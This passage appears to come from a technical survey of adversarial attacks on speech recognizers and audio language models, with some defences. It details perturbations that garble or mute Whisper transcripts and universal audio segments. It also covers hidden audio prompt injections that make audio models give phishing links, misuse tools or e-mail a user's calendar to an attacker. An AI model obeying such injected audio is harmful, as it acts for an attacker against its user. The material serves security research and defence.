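Many home devices combine the signals of several microphones to focus on one direction, and filter out noise before the audio reaches the recognizer. Szurley and Kolter expected these steps to weaken their attack severely, but did not model them and tested the attack only in a chamber without echoes.

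## Attacks on Whisper and on recognizers the attacker cannot inspect

Whisper learned to transcribe from 680,000 hours of recordings, and it copes well with random noise and unfamiliar kinds of speech. It produces text differently from DeepSpeech. An encoder takes the log-mel features of a 30-second window (Whisper pads shorter clips with silence) and uses attention to relate every frame to every other. A decoder then writes the transcript one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, using the encoder's output and the tokens it has already written, until it picks a special end token.

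DeepSpeech emits a symbol for every frame, so its loss has to add up all the alignments of a sentence. Whisper's decoder doesn't work frame by frame, which leaves nothing to align. The loss for a target sentence $t$ is a sum of cross-entropies, one per token:

$$\ell(x+\delta,\,t) = -\sum_i \ln p\big(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1},\ x+\delta\big).$$

Suppose the target has three tokens and the end token, with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.99. The loss is 0.11 + 0.22 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.39. Any loss below $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, guarantees success against greedy decoding. The product of the probabilities is then above 0.5, so each token's own probability is also above 0.5 and greedy decoding picks that token.

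For an untargeted attack, the attacker puts the correct transcript into the formula and raises the sum. Each token is predicted using the tokens before it, so an early mistake can cause errors in later words whose sound the attack barely changed. CTC doesn't have this effect, because it treats the symbols at different frames as independent given the audio.

### Random noise and worst-case noise

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, attacked Whisper about five weeks after its release. With perturbations at signal-to-noise ratios of 35 to 45 dB, they could badly degrade its transcripts or, using Carlini and Wagner's method, replace them with a sentence they chose. At 35 dB, the perturbation has about 0.03% of the recording's power.

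The title refers to the difference between random noise and noise designed by an attacker. The effects of random changes mostly cancel out, as in the linear score of Goodfellow and colleagues. If the loss were linear, random noise in a three-second clip of 48,000 samples would need about $\sqrt{48{,}000} \approx 219$ times the amplitude of the worst-case perturbation, or 47 dB more, to do the same damage. Recognizers are not linear, so this is only a rough guide, but it explains how a model can work in a noisy café and still fail on adversarial noise at 35 dB.

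*Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of white noise and adversarial perturbations on wav2vec 2.0. White noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB changed the word error rate by no more than 0.2 percentage points. An adversarial perturbation at the same ratio, confined to three seconds of each recording, raised the error rate from 2% to as much as 35.6%.

For Whisper, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MORE*, give figures for five model sizes. They ran projected gradient descent, the method of many small sign steps with clipping, on 500 LibriSpeech recordings:

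| Whisper model | WER, unaltered | WER at 35 dB | WER at 30 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 6.7% | 93.2% | 96.2% |
| base | 4.9% | 88.7% | 93.9% |
| small | 3.6% | 75.2% | 85.8% |
| medium | 3.0% | 64.8% | 78.8% |
| large | 3.0% | 33.3% | 47.9% |

No sample changed by more than about 66 units on the 16-bit scale at 35 dB, or 115 at 30 dB. Larger models make fewer errors under attack, although error rates on unaltered recordings hardly differ between models. The error rates under attack also depend on how the attack searches for a perturbation. A different attack by the same team raised the largest model's error rate to 53.7% at 35 dB, so a perturbation of that size can cause an error rate well above 33.3%.

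Multilingual Whisper models are also vulnerable because they predict a language token before the first word, and the rest of the transcript depends on it. Olivier and Raj found that causing a wrong language prediction is a very easy way to degrade the transcript. The attacker only has to change one prediction among about a hundred languages, which is closer to getting a photograph misclassified than to forcing a whole sentence.

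### Transcripts that do not end

DeepSpeech cannot output more symbols than the recording has frames, but Whisper's decoder keeps generating tokens until it produces the end token, and each extra token takes computing time. Gao and colleagues tried to use a single perturbation both to spoil the transcript and to waste computing time.

The white-box attack starts as an ordinary untargeted attack, then switches to a loss with two parts. The first is $p(\text{end}) - p(z)$, where $z$ is the most likely other token at the last position, so lowering it makes the decoder continue. The second part's target is the current transcript without its end token, written twice. After a fixed number of steps, the attack doubles the text again. Doubling is easier than aiming directly for a target hundreds of tokens long, because each doubling starts from text the decoder already produces. These decoders are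 also prone to loops, because a sentence already in the context becomes more likely to appear again.

At 35 dB, the average LibriSpeech transcript grew from 22 tokens to between 214 and 301, depending on the model. SlothSpeech, an earlier attack with the same purpose, reached 80 to 156 tokens. In one example, the model transcribed "The Roman type of all these printers is similar in character" as "and her voice" repeated for 334 tokens.

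The doubling accounts for most of the effect. When Gao and colleagues attacked the smallest model with the doubling alone, on a second set of recordings, transcripts still averaged 270 tokens instead of 19. Yet the word error rate was only 7%, compared with 5.3% without an attack, because they cut each transcript to the length of the correct one before counting errors. The decoder evidently transcribed the sentence correctly and then kept adding words. Without the cut, the inserted words alone would push the error rate well above 1,000%.

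Token counts overstate the total cost somewhat, since a longer transcript makes no extra work for the encoder. An operator can also stop decoding when the text starts to repeat, one of the safeguards that Gao and colleagues suggest. (The end token can serve the opposite purpose too: Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, used a short sound to make the decoder stop before writing anything.)

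### Searching without gradients

All of this requires Whisper's weights, which anyone can download. Many recognizers run on a company's servers and return only an answer.

Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, attacked such a model with a genetic search, as Alzantot and other colleagues did with film reviews. Their target was a small convolutional network that assigns a one-second clip to a command such as "yes", "no", "left" or "stop". Each candidate is a copy of the clip with random noise in some of its samples, and the search favours the copies to which the model gives the highest probability for the attacker's chosen word. The search stops when the model ranks that word first, or after 500 rounds.

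The attack was run on 50 clips of each of ten words, with each of the nine other words as a target, for 4,500 attempts. Of these, 87% succeeded, with a median time of 37 seconds. The noise changed only the eight lowest bits of each sample, so it could shift a sample by at most 255 units. When 23 listeners were tested, they gave the original word in 89% of their answers and the attacker's target word in 0.6%.

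Alzantot and colleagues chose this method partly because they believed that nobody could efficiently differentiate the MFCC calculation. Carlini and Wagner did so within months. The search remains useful when the weights are secret, but it needs the probability of the target word after every query. If a service returns only text, the search usually cannot rank two failed copies, so it has no way to improve on them. A sentence is a far harder target than one word out of ten, and Alzantot and colleagues left sentences to later work.

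### Why a chosen sentence rarely transfers

The alternative is to build the attack on a surrogate, a model whose weights the attacker has. This often works for images. For speech, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *The Faults in our ASRs*, found that targeted attacks generally fail to transfer even between copies of the same recognizer that differ only in the random numbers used to start training. For the phrase "transfer money to my account", they generated 30,000 adversarial recordings from 98 originals. Attacks transferred only when the target was very close to the recognizer's original transcription. When the target was the recognizer's second-choice transcription, 6.5% of low-confidence examples transferred, as did 40% of high-confidence examples, which were more distorted.

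Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for the cause by taking a recognizer apart. Their first attempt, on DeepSpeech, was uninformative, because the transfer rate stayed at 0% whatever they removed. So they built a tiny recurrent recognizer for the spoken digits one to nine, with about 250,000 weights, and trained five copies of it. They made adversarial examples for each copy, tested them on the other four, and repeated the experiment with one part changed at a time:

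| Change to the recognizer or its task | Targeted attacks that transfer |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Learned features replace the MFCCs | 60% |
| A convolutional layer replaces the recurrent one | 88% |
| One label per clip replaces one symbol per frame | 99% |
| Larger vocabulary | 19% |
| Longer sequences of words | 4% |

The output matters most to whether an attack transfers. When the network labels every frame, both models must output the attacker's symbol at frame after frame, and a few mismatches can change the word. Longer sentences are harder to transfer. If each word transferred 42% of the time, independently of the others, a four-word sentence would transfer 3% of the time.

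The large effect of removing the recurrence suggests that an LSTM recognizer is a poor surrogate and a hard target for transfer attacks. An attacker who has the recognizer's weights can still fool it, as the DeepSpeech attack shows. Extending the finding from nine digits to real recognizers is a guess, since the transfer experiment on DeepSpeech gave the same result every time.

Adversarial examples can transfer between large recognizers. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) attributes earlier failed transfers to perturbations that fit DeepSpeech too closely. With more robust perturbations, five of ten target commands transferred to other recognizers at a moderate SNR. The test was small and used short phrases, but it contradicts the view that transfer requires nearly identical models.

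### Recognizers that share their pretraining

Most transfer experiments up to 2021 used recognizers trained from scratch on transcribed speech. Wav2vec 2.0 and related models such as HuBERT, Data2Vec and WavLM start with self-supervised pretraining, in which they learn to predict hidden parts of untranscribed recordings from the parts around them. They then learn to transcribe, usually with the CTC loss.

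Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) showed in *Watch What You Pretrain For* that an attack aimed at a chosen sentence can transfer between such models. They altered 85 LibriSpeech recordings of three to seven seconds, with target sentences of similar length. The attack minimised the summed loss of two surrogates, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, for 10,000 steps. The team kept the version of each perturbation that worked best on a third model, Data2Vec, to avoid one that fitted only the surrogates. They also left dropout on, which switches off random parts of the surrogates at each step. Without dropout, the attack succeeded faster on the surrogates but transferred much worse.

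At an average SNR of 30 dB, the results on 12 other recognizers fell into clear groups:

| Recognizers tested | Targeted score | Untargeted score |
|---|---|---|
| Six pretrained on the same kind of audiobook recordings | 50–81% | 100% |
| Two pretrained on other or additional recordings | about 20% | 100% |
| Four without self-supervised pretraining | 6–8% | 63–91% |

The targeted score is one minus the word error rate measured against the attacker's sentence. A score of 81% means about one word in five was wrong, but it doesn't measure how many transcripts matched the attacker's sentence exactly. The untargeted score is the ordinary word error rate, capped at 100%.

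The models differ in many ways besides pretraining, so Olivier and colleagues also compared versions of wav2vec 2.0 with and without it. Attacks transferred between well-trained pretrained versions reproduced roughly 25% to 46% of the target's characters. Attacks transferred between pretrained and unpretrained versions, in either direction, reproduced at most about 12%.

Olivier and colleagues suggest that perturbations transfer between pretrained models because the models rely on many of the same cues. Speech is full of redundant cues, and people can follow it even after a filter has removed most of the frequencies. Two recognizers trained from scratch can therefore rely on different cues, and a perturbation that imitates the cues used by one has no effect on the other. Pretraining requires a model to predict the sound itself, so it has to learn nearly all the cues, including many that other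 pretrained models also learn. Olivier and colleagues did not measure this overlap, but they tested a related prediction, that an easier target needs less overlap and should transfer better. Using five small recognizers without pretraining, they tried only to put the word "But" at the start of the transcript. This transferred 18% of the time, whereas whole sentences in the 2020 experiments had not transferred at all.

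### Spoiling a transcript from a distance

The four models without pretraining resisted being made to output the target sentence, but they still got most words wrong. It is thus much easier to cause errors than to force a chosen transcript, and the transfer attacks of 2026 all aim only to cause errors.

In *Time Shuffle*, Deng, Ye and colleagues (2026) first cut every phoneme (a single speech sound) into three pieces and shuffled the pieces within each phoneme. People could no longer understand the speech, but wav2vec 2.0 still got about 80% of the words right, and a conformer, which combines attention with convolution, got 76%. CRDNN, which has recurrent layers, fell to 53%. The models evidently get much of their information from stretches of sound shorter than a phoneme.

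Deng and colleagues used this to build perturbations that depend less on the surrogate. At each step, they add the gradient from the original clip to gradients from three shuffled copies, so the perturbation has to work on short-range features in any order. With wav2vec 2.0 as the surrogate, shuffling raised the conformer's word error rate under attack from 12.4% to 24.5%, and CRDNN's from 15.8% to 26.3%. When they added shuffling to six existing attacks, the average error rate on these two models rose from 17.3% to 21.3%, which the abstract reports as a 23% improvement.

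These error rates are modest compared with those in the older experiment. Olivier and colleagues attacked a CRDNN with the same 2.9% error rate on clean speech and raised that rate to 86%, even though they allowed each sample to change by only half as much. They used two surrogates and 10,000 steps, while Deng and colleagues used one surrogate and 30 steps. A long search on several models probably helps transfer more than shuffling does, though nobody has combined the two.

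The attack by Xie and colleagues has to work while the person is still talking. It transcribes the first second or more of an utterance, and a language model, Llama 3 8B, predicts how the sentence will continue. A small network then uses the audio and the text to generate a three-second perturbation for the speech that comes next. The network was trained with gradients from wav2vec 2.0, so the attack is white-box for that model.

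The 35.6% error rate is this system's best result, obtained after one second of listening and with no delay. The same network without any text reached 15.2%. But the system takes 0.6 seconds on average to produce a perturbation, so it cannot achieve the no-delay figures in practice. Averaged over four listening times, the error rates with and without text are 27.9% and 15.6% with no delay, 19.2% and 17.1% with a half-second delay, and 17.0% and 14.2% with a one-second delay. At realistic speeds, the language model therefore adds two or three percentage points.

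It is also unclear how the guess helps. When Xie and colleagues replaced it with the recognizer's own transcript of the coming words, the attack usually got weaker, so the benefit does not come from guessing correctly. Some of it may be chance, because the results vary erratically between neighbouring settings. After one second of listening, for instance, the version without text scored 15.2%, 19.6% and 14.5% as the delay grew.

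Perturbations built for wav2vec 2.0 raised HuBERT's word error rate from 2% to 19%, and those built for HuBERT raised wav2vec 2.0's to 12%. Whisper-small's error rate stayed within about 1.5 points of its 4% rate on clean speech under both sets of perturbations. Xie and colleagues point out that Whisper's decoder can use the surrounding words to correct a damaged stretch of sound, and that Whisper takes log-mel features as input, while the other two models take the raw waveform.

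Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, did get from Whisper to the wav2vec family, by giving up the idea of adding noise to the waveform. They pass the recording through the pretrained model WavLM, which describes each frame by a list of features, and perturb those features. A vocoder, a network that turns features back into sound, then rebuilds the whole recording:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = V\big(E(x) + \delta\big), \qquad \|\delta\| \le 0.1\,\|E(x)\|.$$

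Here $E$ is WavLM and $V$ is the vocoder, and both stay fixed. The attack runs for 50 steps, about ten seconds per recording, to raise Whisper-small's loss on the correct transcript. It also penalizes features that jitter from frame to frame and excess energy above 6,000 Hz.

On Whisper-small itself, the attack caused a word error rate of 75.4%, slightly below the 78.8% of the best gradient attack on the waveform. Its advantage was on models it never used, where the word error rate was 53.0% for Whisper-large, 42.1% for wav2vec 2.0 and 39.8% for HuBERT. Across the transfer tests, the average was 26.6 points higher than for the strongest earlier attack. When the sound was rebuilt without the attack loss, Whisper-small got only 6.6% of the words wrong, so the rebuilding does not explain the errors. The result fits the explanation by Olivier and colleagues, since the perturbation acts directly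 on the kind of features that pretrained models share. But Whisper has no such pretraining, so shared pretraining cannot be the only reason the attack transfers.

Ten volunteers compared original and altered recordings and judged 86% of the pairs indistinguishable. When they wrote down what they heard in the altered ones, they got 5.5% of the words wrong. Liao and colleagues also played altered versions of 100 utterances through a loudspeaker and recorded them with smartphones. The word error rate was 78%, compared with 7% for unaltered recordings played the same way. This is a strong result for an attack through the air, but it comes from three speakers and one indoor setup, and the attack only had to make the transcript wrong, not produce a chosen one.

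As with masked perturbations, a limit on the size of the waveform change is not very informative for this attack, because the vocoder generates every sample from scratch. Small, inaudible shifts in timing may change individual samples a great deal.

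## One sound that works on any recording

Carlini and Wagner needed about an hour to alter one clip, and had to start again for the next. That rules out speech nobody has spoken yet. A universal perturbation gets around this. The attacker computes a single $\delta$ in advance from a training set of recordings $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(J)}$, then uses it on recordings that played no part in the search:

$$\text{minimise } \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \ell\big(f(x^{(j)}+\delta),\,t\big) \quad \text{such that } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

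A targeted attack uses the same target text $t$ for every recording, while an untargeted attack raises the loss of each recording's own transcript. The method resembles expectation over transformations, but it averages over recordings instead of rooms. Only the success rate on unseen recordings matters, because a perturbation might work on the recordings used to build it and fail on others.

The attacker can overlay $\delta$ on the speech or play it before the speech. An overlay has to work over any speech and last about as long as the speech does. A prepended segment can be much shorter, and it leaves the speech unchanged. It fits the formula if the original recording is taken to start with silence and $\delta$ is zero once the speech begins. But no speech plays during the segment, so masking cannot hide it. The segment also affects the transcript only if the network carries its influence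 forward to the words that follow.

### An overlay that spoils DeepSpeech's transcripts

Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, used white-box access to DeepSpeech to build an untargeted overlay. It lasts about nine seconds, and they cut it or pad it with zeros to fit each recording. They count an attack as successful only if the character error rate, the number of edited characters divided by the length of the original transcript, exceeds 50%.

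The algorithm goes through 5,000 training recordings from Common Voice:

1. Start with $\delta = 0$.
2. Add $\delta$ to the next recording. If the character error rate is still below 50%, take small gradient-sign steps to find an extra perturbation $r$ that raises the CTC loss of the original transcript, with a penalty on the size of $r$.
3. Add $r$ to $\delta$ and clip every sample to stay within $\varepsilon$.
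4. Repeat until the success rate on a separate set of recordings is high enough.

A correction that helps with one recording can undo the effect on another, which is why one pass may not be enough. On unseen recordings, the results were:

| Peak of $\delta$ (16-bit units) | Mean relative distortion | Success on DeepSpeech | Success on a WaveNet recognizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −41.9 dB | 56% | – |
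| 150 | −38.3 dB | 72% | 27% |
| 200 | −35.8 dB | 80% | 31% |
| 300 | −32.3 dB | 89% | 42% |
| 400 | −29.8 dB | 88% | 63% |

Random noise with the same peak as the overlay did much less damage to DeepSpeech. At the two loudest settings, the overlay raised the average character error rate above 100%, so it added text as well as garbling what was there.

At −32 dB, this perturbation is about as loud as the ones Carlini and Wagner fitted to individual clips, which averaged −31 dB. But it only causes transcription errors, whereas theirs made the recognizer output a sentence the attacker had chosen.

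The last column is a transfer test, because the search never used the WaveNet model. Neekhara and colleagues don't report how random noise of the same loudness affects that model, so some of the 63% may not be due to the perturbation's design.

Forcing the same text onto every recording is harder, and how hard depends heavily on the type of recognizer. Lu, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models*, tried to make three kinds of recognizer output a fixed target, such as "thank you" or an empty transcript. LAS, an attention model like Lingvo, was the most vulnerable. The RNN-T, which writes text as the audio arrives and takes its own earlier output into account, resisted overlays, especially on long utterances. But a prepended segment could force the same short target on utterances of any length. The CTC model resisted both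 kinds of attack.

A plausible reason is that a segment played before the speech would have to suppress a CTC model's output on hundreds of later frames, whereas an attention decoder can simply stop generating text.

### Making Whisper stop before the first word

In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues learned a segment that makes Whisper's decoder pick its end token immediately. With $\oplus$ for joining two pieces of audio, they solve

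$$\text{maximise } \prod_{j=1}^{J} P\big(y_1 = \text{end} \mid \delta \oplus x^{(j)}\big) \quad \text{such that } \|\delta\|_\infty \le 0.02,$$

where $y_1$ is the first token of the transcript and audio samples range from −1 to 1. The attack has so much leverage because of the way Whisper writes:

1. The decoder first receives tokens for the start, the language and the task. It then computes a probability for every token that could come next, including the end token.
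2. If the end token comes out on top, Whisper stops and returns an empty transcript, however much speech follows in the audio.
3. The attacker therefore has to change one prediction instead of a whole series. An attack that got each token right 95% of the time, independently, would produce an 18-token sentence in 40% of cases but a single token in 95%.
4. The end token is the right target for every recording, whatever the speaker says, so one segment can serve for all of them.
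5. After a wrong word, the decoder can still get later words right. After the end token there are no later words.

Raina and colleagues trained a separate segment for each of eight Whisper models, using about 2,900 LibriSpeech recordings and white-box access. Each segment lasts 0.64 seconds. If the speech peaks at half the full range, a cap of 0.02 corresponds to a relative distortion of −28 dB. They then tested the segments on unseen LibriSpeech recordings, on three other English collections (TED talks, BBC broadcasts and Common Voice sentences), and on translation into English from French, German, Russian and Korean:

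| Whisper model | Muted, English-only version | Muted, multilingual version | Multilingual, other English collections | Multilingual, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.0–99.3% | 94.2–99.9% |
| base | 99.0% | 99.5% | 97.4–99.9% | 7.9–73.1% |
| small | 98.6% | 98.7% | 93.5–99.5% | 39.2–65.7% |
| medium | 99.5% | 97.8% | 95.2–96.9% | 10.5–50.7% |

A random segment did not mute any recordings. Whisper has a check for recordings without speech, but the attack never triggered it, so the segment does not work by making Whisper treat the recording as silence.

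The attack failed on only a few recordings, mostly long ones. For the multilingual tiny model, their normal transcripts averaged 75 words, compared with 18 for the rest, and the attack still cut them to an average of 11. Gradients suggest that the attack fails when the speech influences the first token more than the segment does. In this model, the first token was about 170 times as sensitive to the segment as to the speech when the attack succeeded, but only about half as sensitive to the segment as to the speech when it failed.

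The translation results are harder to interpret because the test changed the task and the spoken language at once. Raina and colleagues suggest that the attack works less well the further a language is from English. Their figures only partly support this, since the segment for the small model muted 66% of Korean recordings and 53% of French ones, and the segment for the medium model muted German recordings at a rate 40 percentage points higher than French ones.

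None of the segments worked on another size of Whisper without retraining; the success rate was 0% in all six tests. Raina and colleagues attribute this to the end token having no sound, so each model can represent it in its own way, whereas every model has to learn roughly the same sound for "hi". They checked this by comparing the token's position relative to ordinary words in different models. In the English-only models, its position varied much more than that of ordinary tokens. But four of the six pairs of multilingual models met the condition the researchers had set for a shared sound to be possible, so the explanation does not fully account for the failures.

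Training a segment on several models at once helped somewhat. One such segment muted both tiny.en and base.en on more than 98% of recordings but had no effect on small.en, even though it was also one of the training models.

An attacker could use such a segment to get hate speech past automated moderation. A speaker could also use it to keep a private conversation from being transcribed.

### Quieter segments and partial suppression

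Raina and colleagues call their segment imperceptible because it is short and quiet, but they did no listening test. They note that its energy is spread fairly evenly over all frequencies, so it probably sounds like static. Half a second of static before someone speaks may not arouse suspicion, but listeners may still hear it.

Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, tested how much quieter and shorter the segment could be, using TED talks and two of the smaller models. With the amplitude cap lowered by 12 dB, from 0.02 to 0.005, a 0.64-second segment still muted every recording for tiny.en and 98% for small.en. At 0.0025, the rates fell to 74% and 9%. A 0.4-second segment capped at 0.005 muted 80% and 95%. They also judged audibility only by amplitude and length, without listeners.

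Partial suppression relaxes the original objective by rewarding a high probability for the end token at any of the first several positions, instead of requiring it in the first. Some words may still be transcribed, but the segment might not need to be as long or as loud. For tiny.en, a 0.3-second segment muted 88% of recordings this way, compared with 38% under the original objective.

The evidence that the relaxed version can use a quieter sound is much weaker. At a cap of 0.0025, it muted 43% of recordings, compared with 74% for the original. Wong and Shen argue for lowering the cap to 0.00125 because the word error rate there was 97%. That figure looks doubtful, because the transcripts were nearly as long as without an attack and another measure of their similarity to the correct text had hardly changed.

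On small.en, the search for a partial attack did not converge. Most settings were also run only once, and the results vary a lot. At the same stated length, loudness and position, the original attack muted tiny.en on 80% of recordings in one experiment and 99.5% in another. A difference of a few points between the two methods therefore means little, though the gain at 0.3 seconds is probably too large to be chance.

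### From a false transcript to a false instruction

An audio language model feeds encoded sound into a large language model, usually together with a typed or spoken instruction. Qwen2-Audio, for example, connects an encoder based on Whisper's to a language model with seven billion weights. Such models can answer questions about a recording. Some can also call tools by outputting a command in a fixed format that other software carries out.

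A false transcript does harm when a person or a program relies on it. If the model can call tools, its false output may be a command, which the software may run before anyone reads it.

Muting also works on these models. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) reports that universal segments could silence a model or make it ignore the typed instruction and do a different task, each with a success rate above 95%. Some segments suppressed the output only for speakers of a certain gender or language, so a test on a few voices could miss them.

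Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, attacked Qwen2-Audio with white-box access. In the targeted attacks, the model was given only the adversarial sound, which was not added to a recording or accompanied by a typed instruction. The three target outputs were "Hey Qwen" alone and the same greeting followed by an order either to delete calendar events or to send money. The sounds lasted two or four seconds, with peaks of 1% or 10% of full range, and the model output the exact target in all ten trials of every setting.

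However, the test checked only what the model wrote. Qwen2-Audio was not connected to a calendar or a bank account, and Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that a real assistant might have a separate wake-word detector or ask for a password.

Their untargeted attack is a universal overlay. They trained four seconds of noise on 100 LibriSpeech clips to push the encoder's output as far as possible from its output for the clean clip. This leaves the language model out of the calculation, which makes the search much cheaper. (*Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) describes a universal targeted attack that also goes through the encoder alone.) On 2,000 other clips, they compared the transcripts with those of the clean audio:

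| Peak of the noise | WER, random noise | WER, universal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of full range | 21% | 28% |
| 10% of full range | 21% | 55% |

The quieter noise is barely more damaging than random noise. It peaks at about 330 units on the 16-bit scale, close to the 300 that ruined 89% of DeepSpeech's transcripts. The two experiments used different recordings, objectives and measures of success, but the difference in results suggests that a universal overlay is less effective against the newer model. The louder noise works better, but it would be plainly audible under most speech.

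Sadasivan and colleagues played their sounds through a Chromebook's loudspeaker and recorded them with an iPhone. A targeted sound built without simulated distortion never worked, and adding time shifts and random noise to the search did not help. When the search also removed random frequency bands, success rose to 100%, or to 70% if the noise was left out. The team did not simulate room echoes, the most important ingredient in Protopopov's attack on wav2vec. Removing frequency bands may partly substitute for simulating echoes, because a room also weakens some frequencies and the sound has to work without them.

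The 100% comes from ten random seeds for the model's output, so it shows that the model responded consistently, not that the sound would work in other rooms. Telling the model to ignore background noise made no difference to the attack targeting "Hey Qwen".

### A recording that overrides the user's request

In these experiments the attacker supplies a sound and the model misinterprets it. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who alters a recording that a user will later give to a model, perhaps with a request to summarise it. The attacker does not know what the user will ask. This is a form of prompt injection, in which material that a model should only analyse controls its behaviour.

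The attack is therefore universal over requests rather than recordings. For each target response, Chen and colleagues altered one 15-second recording using 100 user requests, then tested it with 100 others. On one model, recordings trained on a single request produced the intended behaviour in 18% to 65% of tests with new requests, while those trained on many requests did so in more than 77%. Adding a loss term that rewards the model's attention to the altered audio improved the results in both cases.

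They tested 13 open models with white-box access. The target responses included claiming to hear nothing, refusing to help, stating a falsehood and passing on a phishing link. Averaged over the models, the attack produced each kind of response in 84% to 94% of tests. SpeechGPT was the exception, at 15% to 42%. It converts all sound into a vocabulary of only 1,000 audio tokens, which probably leaves the attacker too few options.

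Three of the models could call tools. The altered recordings made them run a web search, download a file, or read the user's calendar and e-mail it to the attacker, with average success rates between 79% and 96%. These attacks work for a reason similar to the one for Whisper's end token. A language model continues from the text it has already written, so the attacker only has to force a short opening that commits the model to an action. With Voxtral-Mini, the calendar attack succeeded in only 59% of tests, because the model often asked the user to confirm before it sent the e-mail.

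Longer recordings are harder to attack here too. When Chen and colleagues altered only 15 seconds of a recording, the attack's success rate on the smallest model fell from 97% for a one-minute clip to 58% for a ten-minute clip. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised the rate to 89%.

To hide the changes, they shaped the perturbation to resemble the echo of a room. For speech, this gave an average SNR of 29 dB and a PESQ score of 3.16 out of 4.5. But they measured both against a version of the recording with ordinary echo already added, so the figures don't count the echo itself, which is the most obvious difference from the original. They also didn't test with listeners whether the changes were "imperceptible", as the title claims.

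Chen and colleagues also sent the recordings to three models that Microsoft and Mistral host as commercial services, using examples that had already worked on their own copies of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini:

| Behaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral-Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral-Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses to help | 98% | 93% | 65% |
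| States a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Gives a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Changes its persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The attackers could not see inside the services or learn the exact format of the tool instructions. But the first two columns are not far from white-box results, because the attackers had open versions of the same models. Voxtral-Small is a better test of transfer because its language model is different from Voxtral-Mini's and much larger. The two share an audio encoder, which may be why the attack still caused tool misuse in 41% of tests on Voxtral-Small. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that transfer between unrelated model families remains weak.

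## Defences that clean or check the audio, and how they fare against informed attackers

Minimal perturbations are fragile. Noise too weak to disturb DeepSpeech on ordinary recordings was enough to remove Carlini and Wagner's target sentences. A defender can exploit this difference by altering every recording before recognition, in the hope of destroying the perturbation and sparing the speech. Alternatively, the defender can transcribe each recording before and after altering it, and reject it if the two transcripts disagree.

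Cleaning the audio and checking it both work well against attackers who don't know about the defence. But an attacker who expects the audio to be changed can prepare for it, as Carlini and Wagner did for noise and MP3 compression. A defence's test results therefore mean little unless we know how much the attacker knew. An attack designed with full knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack.

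### Rounding, smoothing and resampling

Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, tested several simple ways to clean audio, including rounding each sample to the nearest multiple of 256, replacing each sample with the median of its neighbours, and halving the sampling rate and then restoring it. They first tested the genetic attack on single spoken commands, with the attack designed without knowledge of the defence. Rounding cut the attack's success rate from 84% to 2.1%, while accuracy on ordinary commands fell only from 89.2% to 89.0%. The attack could change each sample by at most 5 units, so rounding usually erased the change. For example, 1,000 and 1,005 both round to 1,024.

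An attacker who knows the rounding rule can stick to multiples of 256, which rounding leaves unchanged. With adaptive versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack, Yang and colleagues beat all three methods on 90% to 100% of recordings. The perturbations were louder, though, with average relative distortion rising from about −36 dB to between −21 and −24 dB for resampling and median smoothing, and to about −10 dB for rounding. Yang and colleagues suggest that people would not notice the increase for rounding, but this is hard to believe when the perturbation's peak is around 30% of the recording's.

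### Comparing the first half with the whole

Yang and colleagues had more hope for a check that leaves the audio alone. It transcribes the first part of a clip, usually half, and compares the result with an equally long piece from the start of the full transcript. Two of their examples show the idea:

| | Ordinary clip | Altered clip |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | then good bye said the rats and they went home | hey google please cancel my medical appointment |
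| First half transcribed alone | then good bye said the raps | he goes cancer |
| Same number of words from the full transcript | then good bye said the rats | hey google please |
| Word error rate between the last two rows | 17% | 100% |

Cutting an ordinary recording in two damages the transcription only of the word at the cut. Cutting an adversarial recording disrupts more of the transcription because the attack optimised the whole clip at once, and its loss did not require the first half to produce the attacker's words on its own. DeepSpeech also processes the audio in both directions, so sounds in the second half help to produce the first words.

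The usual score for such a detector is the AUC, the probability that it rates a random altered clip as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. The AUC is 1 for perfect detection and 0.5 for guessing. Against attackers unaware of the check, it was 0.936 on Common Voice and 0.930 on LibriSpeech. A small LSTM that Yang and colleagues trained for the same task scored lower, with 0.712 and 0.645 on the same datasets.

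They also attacked the check themselves. Changing only the first half of the audio worked on 2% of clips, and attacking the two halves separately and joining them failed. Their best attempt added a second loss for the first part:

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\big[\ell(x+\delta,\,t) + \ell\big((x+\delta)_k,\,t_k\big)\big],$$

where the subscript $k$ means "the first part of". If the attacker knew where the defender would cut, the AUC fell to 0.607. If the defender cut at a random point, it stayed at 0.785, even when the attacker had prepared for three cuts. Yang and colleagues concluded that the check could resist adaptive attacks.

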